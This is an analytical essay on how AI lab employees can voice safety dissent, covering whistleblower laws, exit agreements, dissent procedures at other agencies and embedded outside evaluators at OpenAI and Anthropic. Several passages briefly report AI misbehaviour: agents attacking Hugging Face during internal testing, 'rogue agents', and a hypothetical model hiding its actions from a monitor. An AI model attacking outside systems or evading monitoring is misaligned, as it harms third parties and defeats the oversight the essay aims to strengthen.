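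The recommendation goes further than a request for more testing, which would not make an unreadable model readable. In that respect it is dissent about the approach. But Korbak and colleagues accept large neural networks, and their safety work depends on a feature of the current ones. A company too attached to its founding method should have found their request easy to grant, because they wanted to keep part of the existing method and feared that labs would abandon it for something more powerful.

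## Contracts, secrecy rules and whistleblower law

Tomek Korbak and his two colleagues disagreed with OpenAI about whether they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Such rules can keep staff quiet regardless of what anyone at a lab believes about technology, because engineers sign the same contract whether or not they think scaling is a mistake.

A confidentiality agreement forbids employees from revealing what they learn at work, such as test results or the design of an unreleased model. They may still give opinions that draw only on public facts. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals no secret. Equity makes both easier to enforce. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which vest (become the employee's own) over several years and can usually be sold only when the company arranges a sale. A company that can cancel vested shares,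 or leave someone out of the next sale, can punish a critic without going to court.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or tell anyone that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing all the equity they had already earned. Documents Vox published a few days later showed that OpenAI could also exclude former staff from share sales, and that it had given some of them only a week to sign.

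Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, refused to sign OpenAI's exit documents. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at stake at nearly $2 million. In a statement that thezvi reproduced, Kokotajlo said the paperwork and OpenAI's messages had made it clear he would lose the equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the same month, also refused to sign, though signing would have brought him equity worth close to $1 million.

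Sam Altman wrote on May 18 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should never have existed. He said he had not known about it. Vox then found his signature on 2023 company documents that gave OpenAI this power. On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other, and dropped the clause from its standard paperwork. Kokotajlo welcomed the change but noted that it had taken public pressure.

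OpenAI's power to cancel former employees' equity could deter criticism even if, as Altman said, the company never used it. Suppose a former employee with $2 million in equity thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company would cancel it if they criticised the company. Speaking out then has an expected cost of $200,000 and brings no income. Most people would keep quiet in that position, and the company would never have to carry out the threat.

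In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

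The SEC's rule is useful because the regulator can act against a contract without judging whether AI is dangerous, but it covers only securities violations. An employee who warned that a model might escape human control would have to show that the company had misled investors about that risk. That will become easier to argue if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders.

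### Dangers that break no law

Most American employers can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some dismissals, but as the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter complained, these laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues explain that there is no single federal whistleblower law. One federal act protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but only if they work for the government. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

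Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has shielded people who give trade secrets in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends a regulator a confidential test result about a danger that no statute covers could therefore lose their job and face a lawsuit.

Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face as an example. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen it and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

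### California

California tried to fill part of this gap with SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts advising the governor, had recommended clear protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside evaluators. Legislators adopted only the whistleblower protection, and narrowed it. Late changes to the bill removed contractors from its coverage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

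California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, courts may have to decide which reading is right.

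A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The attack on Hugging Face was one of the listed types, but someone who had foreseen exactly what happened would have struggled to show a risk of $1 billion in damage.

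Under SB 53, covered employees may take such a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The law does not list journalists, the public or outside evaluators, so it would not directly protect a researcher for what they told an evaluator such as METR. A frontier developer may not use any policy or contract to prevent a permitted report, so an exit agreement may not ban taking one to the attorney general.

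Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. SB 53 gives them more violations to report by creating new legal duties for companies. For example, any employee may report to the authorities that their lab has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or has not followed its own published safety framework.

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the reporting employee monthly and share reports with officers and directors quarterly. An employee can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for their belief. LawAI points out that someone who uses the channel properly could lose their anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53.

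Under SB 53, an employee who sues has to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. This rule would help employees in cases like OpenAI's dismissals, where an employee may have both raised a concern and mishandled a document. A court can also stop the punishment temporarily, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to do so.

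A large developer that breaks its own safety framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, but one that punishes the employee who reported it risks a state fine of only up to $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in about ten and a half minutes. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat because it could also bring damages and lawyers' fees.

SB 53 covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only two such companies, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic is probably now covered too, because Jared Kaplan said that most of its 2026 models took less than this, which suggests that at least one took more. A computing threshold is an odd test for protecting dissent, because staff could have fewer rights at a lab that finds a way to build dangerous models with less computing power.

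### New York

New York's RAISE Act does not itself protect employees who report safety incidents. An early version contained protections against retaliation, as Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new state office, but it has no section on retaliation and gives individuals no right to sue. The act does not apply until January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

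The state's older and more general law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is much more useful. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Employees usually have to try to tell their employer before going to a public body. RAISE leaves these rights in place, so a contractor testing models in New York has more protection than one in San Francisco.

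### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act. This provision has been in force since August 2, 2026. The European AI Office had already opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Employers who punish a whistleblower must prove that the punishment had nothing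 to do with the report, and no contract can take these rights away.

But the report has to concern a breach of EU law. Ignoring a danger can itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive also counts acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as breaches. However, the AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers could dispute whether a training plan falls under the exemption. The directive works through the laws of member states, so it helps staff in Dublin or Paris more than those in California.

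Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, outside the EU. British law protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is "likely" to be in danger, even if no law has been broken. But a British employment tribunal has read "likely" to mean more probable than not, so a researcher who thinks a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening may not be protected.

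### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 victims. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill also applies to security problems, so it would probably cover a memo like Aschenbrenner's about model theft.

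Grassley's bill would cover both current and former employees, according to a release on Capitol Releases from when he introduced it. They would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department did not act. They could get their jobs back, along with compensation and twice their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration.

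AIWI, the nonprofit for AI insiders, has proposed amendments to address three gaps in the bill. The bill has no general ban, like the SEC's, on contracts that discourage reporting. It does not let a court intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, and it does not protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed.

The bill has support from both parties and from 22 groups, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. But Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, records no progress since the Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and it was still a proposal in late August. At the end of October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and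 ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman to ask him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, which suggests that federal law did not already protect them.

Federal law could reduce whistleblower protection. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. General employment laws such as New York's would be more likely to survive because they are not about AI.

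| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Where a report may go | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Specific danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, managers, certain colleagues | In force |
| California's general law | All employees | Illegal acts, including breaches of SB 53 | Government bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | In force |
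| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Anyone may report an incident, without protection | New state office | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Illegal acts and specific dangers to the public | Supervisors and public bodies | In force |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities, and sometimes the public | In force since August 2, 2026 |
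| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees | Illegal acts, security problems and specific dangers | Inside the company or to authorities | A bill in committee |

### What the labs promise

Where the law doesn't cover a situation, staff depend on their employer's own policy. OpenAI published its policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, promising not to retaliate and offering a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns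 in public. xAI's 2025 risk framework includes only a brief statement that employees may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

Anthropic's promise about public criticism is unusually generous, since SB 53 doesn't protect public statements. But the company's anonymous channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself permits something dangerous has no breach to report.

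The labs' safety frameworks score low in outside evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between the median and this combined best practice was largest in governance, where the two scores were 20 and 75 percent. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

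These scores rate companies' written commitments, not their conduct, so a high score does not mean that staff feel free to speak. The scores matter for whistleblowers because SB 53 lets employees report a lab for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A lab that has promised only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking that promise, so its staff have no breach to report. Vague frameworks therefore reduce employees' legal protection.

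In September 2026 the White House also chose to rely on company promises. According to Lau and colleagues, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls, oversight teams and external auditors. Less than two weeks later, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest dismissals showed the danger of leaving oversight to the companies.

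### One objection under several laws

Suppose Maya trains models at OpenAI in San Francisco, and the company plans to train a model ten times larger than its last. The plan is lawful, and the company has followed its framework. Maya believes that nobody can control a large neural network once it is much more capable than the people overseeing it, and that more testing would not help. She wants to tell the state attorney general.

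Maya is probably not a covered employee, because her job is to train models, not manage their risks. California's general whistleblower law would not protect her either, since she is not reporting anything illegal. OpenAI could lawfully dismiss her for the report.

If she moved to the safety team, she would probably be covered. A model that evades control is one of the dangers listed in SB 53, and it could easily kill more than 50 people. She could also show that her belief is reasonable, since many AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. She would have more difficulty showing that the danger is "specific", because her argument applies equally to every large model at every lab. OpenAI's lawyers would say that this makes it a general view about technology. A court might disagree, but she would risk her career by relying on that.

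Suppose that Maya has also seen a test in which the current model hid its actions from a monitor, and that OpenAI left this out of its published assessment of the model's risks.

| Law | Report that the whole approach is unsafe | Report about the missing test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if Maya is on the safety team | Doubtful, because the danger may not be specific | Probably protected |
| California's general law | Not protected | Protected if she reasonably believes that OpenAI's statement was materially misleading |
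| New York's general law, if she worked there | Doubtful for the same reason, though she need not show 50 victims | Probably protected |
| EU rules, if she worked in Paris | Protected only if she can point to a breach, such as a failure to assess the risk | Probably protected |
| The federal bill, if Congress passed it | Doubtful, because the danger must be specific | Probably protected |

None of these laws mentions scaling, but together they protect employees who report a specific problem within that approach much better than those who object to the approach itself. Legislators had good reason to require specificity, because without it an employee could disclose trade secrets on a hunch, and companies and courts could not tell a warning from an opinion. Still, the effect resembles Kuhn's account of science, in which scientists consider a criticism only if it is framed as a solvable problem.

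Even a protected report might achieve little. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. Maya could keep her job and still see the training go ahead on schedule.

### Secrecy or belief

Contracts clearly explain some of the silence. On June 4, 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, Kokotajlo spoke out and the "Right to Warn" letter appeared. The press coverage that led OpenAI to back down may also have encouraged the signers, so the timing does not prove that the clauses had kept them silent. But a promise of lifelong silence with $2 million at stake is enough to keep someone quiet, whether or not they share the lab's belief in scaling.

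People's statements once they were free to speak are more informative. As with the other resignations over safety, scaling was hardly anyone's main objection. Kokotajlo came fairly close, writing that there was a lot nobody understood about how neural networks work or whether they would stay aligned with human interests. But he asked for more safety research and openness, not for a different kind of AI.

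Confidentiality rules also do little to explain why objections to the approach are so rare. They stop staff from revealing a failed test or a new architecture, but anybody can say that scaling is a mistake without giving away a secret. If secrecy were the main cause, lab employees would keep quiet about particular models but criticise the approach in general terms. They do keep quiet about particular models, and more than a thousand of them have warned the public in general terms, but hardly any have warned about the approach. Self-selection or commitment to the approach explains this pattern better than secrecy does.

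Secrecy can still make a general objection less convincing. A critic of scaling who has left a lab can't show outsiders the internal results that would support the argument, so it sounds abstract. The influence of equity is harder to separate from belief in the founding bet, because an Anthropic engineer's shares will be worth most if large networks keep improving and customers keep paying for them. The contract that rewards the engineer for staying therefore also gives them a personal stake in the bet.

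Better evidence may come from the annual summaries of covered employees' reports under SB 53, which California's attorney general must publish from January 2027. If the first summary lists dozens of reports, fear of contracts and retaliation had probably been holding many people back. A low number would be harder to interpret, because staff might have had little to report, distrusted the law, or had concerns not specific enough for it to protect.

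## Procedures meant to protect disagreement, and how they have worked

Whistleblower laws protect some people who report a danger, but rarely require anyone to respond to the report. Several US agencies have procedures that require a response or protect the person reporting in other ways. These procedures have been in use for decades, so an AI lab that wanted to copy them could see where they worked.

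### Four procedures outside AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, lets its employees file a Differing Professional Opinion against an established agency position:

1. The employee first tries to settle the matter informally, then writes down the agency's position, their own view and what could go wrong.
2. A senior manager appoints a panel of three people who had no part in the decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the seats.
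3. The panel interviews the employee and makes a recommendation, and the manager responsible decides in writing.
4. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official, and can ask the NRC to publish the file.

The engineers who wrote memos about the space shuttle's seals had no comparable right to an answer. Engineers who have that right can still wait years for one. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, warned that worn tubes in steam generators could leak more in an accident than the agency assumed. An expert committee did not report on his case until 2001, when it found merit in several of his points. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the reactors should shut down until their owner had dealt with new evidence about earthquakes. The NRC rejected his view and his appeal the next year, but outsiders could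 read both sides' reasoning.

Employees use the procedure only a few times a year. In a 2018 internal study, some who had used it, or a related process for objecting to a draft document, said they had suffered for it, for example through worse appraisals. Staff still feared retaliation even though it was formally banned.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send a message disagreeing with a foreign policy, and the message must reach the department's leaders. The policy planning staff acknowledges it within about two days and must normally reply in full within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals, but they don't require the department to change the policy.

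Archer Blood, one of the first diplomats to send such a dissent, protested in April 1971 against American silence over mass killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger had him moved out of his post. In 2017 about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could fall quickly, and it fell about a month later. Unlike Boisjoly's warning, all three messages reached the top through the channel, but the leaders who received them had already chosen the policies in question.

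After the loss of Columbia, the accident investigators recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, who report outside the chain that runs a programme and do not depend on its budget. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and the likely consequences, and present these to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

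In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off part of the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. The two officials did not press the matter, since the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went safely. Their advice was rejected honestly, in that they stated their objections, Griffin took responsibility, and everybody knew about the disagreement before the launch. In early 2009, by contrast, managers put off a launch for about a month of testing because engineers were worried about a valve that had cracked on the previous flight.

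Aviation has a reporting procedure for people who want to avoid an argument. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and told their own company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system, and NASA took it over in 1976 because pilots did not trust the body that could take away their licences. Pilots, mechanics and controllers send reports to NASA, whose analysts may phone with questions before they return the part of the form with the sender's name and remove other identifying details. The analysts send out an alert if the danger is urgent. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty.

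The aviation incident reporting system has received more than two million reports. Pilots use it far more than diplomats and nuclear engineers use their dissent channels. This seems to be because pilots get something in return for reporting, their bosses don't learn who reported, and the reports describe events without accusing anyone of choosing the wrong policy.

AI labs seem to need a way to share incident reports with each other. In September 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI staffer who had told TIME that the company's rogue agents looked to outsiders like a big warning shot, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". If staff at other labs had read about the earlier incidents, they could have checked their own test environments.

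### Committees, trusts and surveys

The labs have more committees than reporting systems. OpenAI created a Safety Advisory Group under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. The group advised the chief executive, whose decisions the board could reverse. The board's Safety and Security Committee now also oversees safety. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and colleagues, they sent a letter to both bodies and to the Mission Advisory Council.

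A committee depends on the people who bring it evidence, and at OpenAI those people kept changing. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company reassigned its first head of preparedness in mid-2024. Of the two executives who took over, one left and the other moved to recruiting. OpenAI hired a new head from Anthropic in February 2026, and in August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. An official five months into the job has little standing to tell a chief executive to stop, though none of this proves that anyone wanted to silence the team. Other labs are mostly no better. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had an executive in charge of risk. Most got zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

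The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and have the formal power to elect a majority of its board, which can replace the chief executive. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. An ordinary engineer would also normally report breaches of the company's safety policy through its internal process rather than to the trust. AIWI notes that Anthropic has published a policy on such reporting, but still considers OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab.

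OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells managers to listen and to escalate problems promptly. OpenAI says it has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024 and that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Those teams are well placed to investigate harassment or a leak. But if an engineer reports that a safety argument is wrong, someone has to judge the argument, and all four teams work for the company that made it. An NRC-style panel, with one member the engineer proposed, would suit that kind of complaint better.

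When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it also surveyed 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Some at first gave answers suggesting that it could. When Anthropic followed up, they said they had meant something else or had become more doubtful on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 thought the model had reached that point.

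Checking only one side's answers biases the result, even though it is sensible to check what people meant. Suppose that 8 of 20 employees think a model has crossed the threshold and 12 do not, but a quarter of each group misread the question and gave the opposite answer. Nine people then say yes. If the company questions only those nine, three correct themselves and the count falls to six, which is further from the true figure of eight than the original nine. The follow-up also shows employees which answer leads to a conversation with the people running the assessment, so some may avoid that answer next time.

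### Outsiders inside the labs

Outside evaluators don't need promotions from the lab and can publish, but until recently labs had a lot of control over what evaluators published. In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary about Claude Mythos 5.1, although METR signed off on the final text (METR, 2026). Most such reviews also came late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

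METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, alongside an internal review and METR's. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but thought several steps of the argument were weak. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about one model, but it would be a mistake to make a habit of relying on it for later, more capable ones, because NASA came to accept foam strikes on the space shuttle in the same way, after earlier flights had survived them.

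In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

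If METR is right, the main reason for calling the risk low disappears as the models improve, and the company is working to improve them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, but Anthropic trained Claude, so the review is hardly independent.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it. It did neither, which is mildly encouraging because the review was unflattering and a stock-market listing was approaching.

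On September 12, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Within a week, Geoffrey Hinton had backed a letter setting conditions for such evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reported that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

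The first results came on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected of future models. The timing suggests that METR's view influenced the disclosure, but Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

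METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, although METR could say that evidence had been redacted and give its conclusions.

Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government supervisor. The October review suggests that METR's staff will criticise their friends' employer, but it doesn't answer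 the objection about authority.

### What became of Altman's promise

OpenAI's version arrived on November 16 as a set of pilots. One of the four evaluators, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Its terms, as set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, are unusually easy to check:

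- The work lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff it sends.
- OpenAI decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce can take a dispute to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the full findings without redactions.

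Transluce wrote that this access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit because agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth partner, Goodfire, studies how models work internally, and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than oversight. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

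Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Two months after the promise, OpenAI had given outsiders more access than before, but much less than Altman had described.

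### What staff will tell an outsider

Evaluators also need employees to be candid. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer what they never told their managers, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. But they may also hold back because they are afraid or think speaking up is futile. Some worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or about creating a record that the company knew of a danger, which could count against it in court. A shared financial interest can also keep a whole group silent. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people behaved dishonestly together when they shared the reward, and staff with equity all gain when a launch goes well.

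OpenAI's rules add another obstacle. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its staff, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Suppose that 200 people work on a model, OpenAI has approved 20 of them, and three of the 200 know about a flaw in its monitoring. If approval has nothing to do with who knows about the flaw, the chance that none of the three is on the list is

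$\frac{\binom{180}{3}}{\binom{200}{3}} \approx 0.73$

If only half of the approved staff would be candid, the evaluators have about a 14 percent chance of hearing about the flaw from someone on the list.

Under the terms that Mowshowitz reproduced, Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is reasonable because an employee can be wrong, and Apollo is allowed to say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm a point. But an employee who knows that OpenAI will be asked to confirm a remark may expect the company to work out who made it. OpenAI staff have also just seen colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with outside evaluators.

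Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what a confidentiality agreement allows. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, which seems risky. If everybody's bonus depends on a clean review, anyone who reports a problem costs their colleagues money. Paying individuals for reports that turn out to be useful would avoid this.

### November 2023

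OpenAI's board was meant to be a stronger safeguard than any hotline. It controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit, owed its duty to the mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, director and the company's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. He later testified that he didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

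On November 17 four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. By November 20 more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

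How much of that near-unanimity was sincere? If c is the share of staff who agreed with the letter, and all of them signed, then the share who signed is

$c + (1-c) \times f$

where f is the chance that someone who disagreed signed anyway. About 95 percent signed. If 90 percent agreed, half of the others signed against their own judgement. If only 70 percent agreed, 83 percent of the others did. As the list grew, refusing became more conspicuous, and Asch's students had given in to far smaller majorities. Some employees did report pressure to sign, but no one has published an anonymous survey that would settle the figure.

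Employees also had a financial reason to side with Altman. They were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. They were also loyal to him and to colleagues whose jobs were at risk. Their support for him was reasonable too, because the board told them very little about why it had acted, and even those who trusted the directors had no evidence with which to defend them.

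The letter is therefore weak evidence that employees cared little about safety. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted over a breakdown of trust, not product safety. But Helen Toner, a departing director, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which makes trust and safety hard to separate in this case. Belief in scaling explains little, since nobody was proposing to give it up. The strategic bet that the world needed OpenAI at the front may have mattered more. Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. People who had made that bet would find this absurd, but so would people who simply wanted to keep their jobs.

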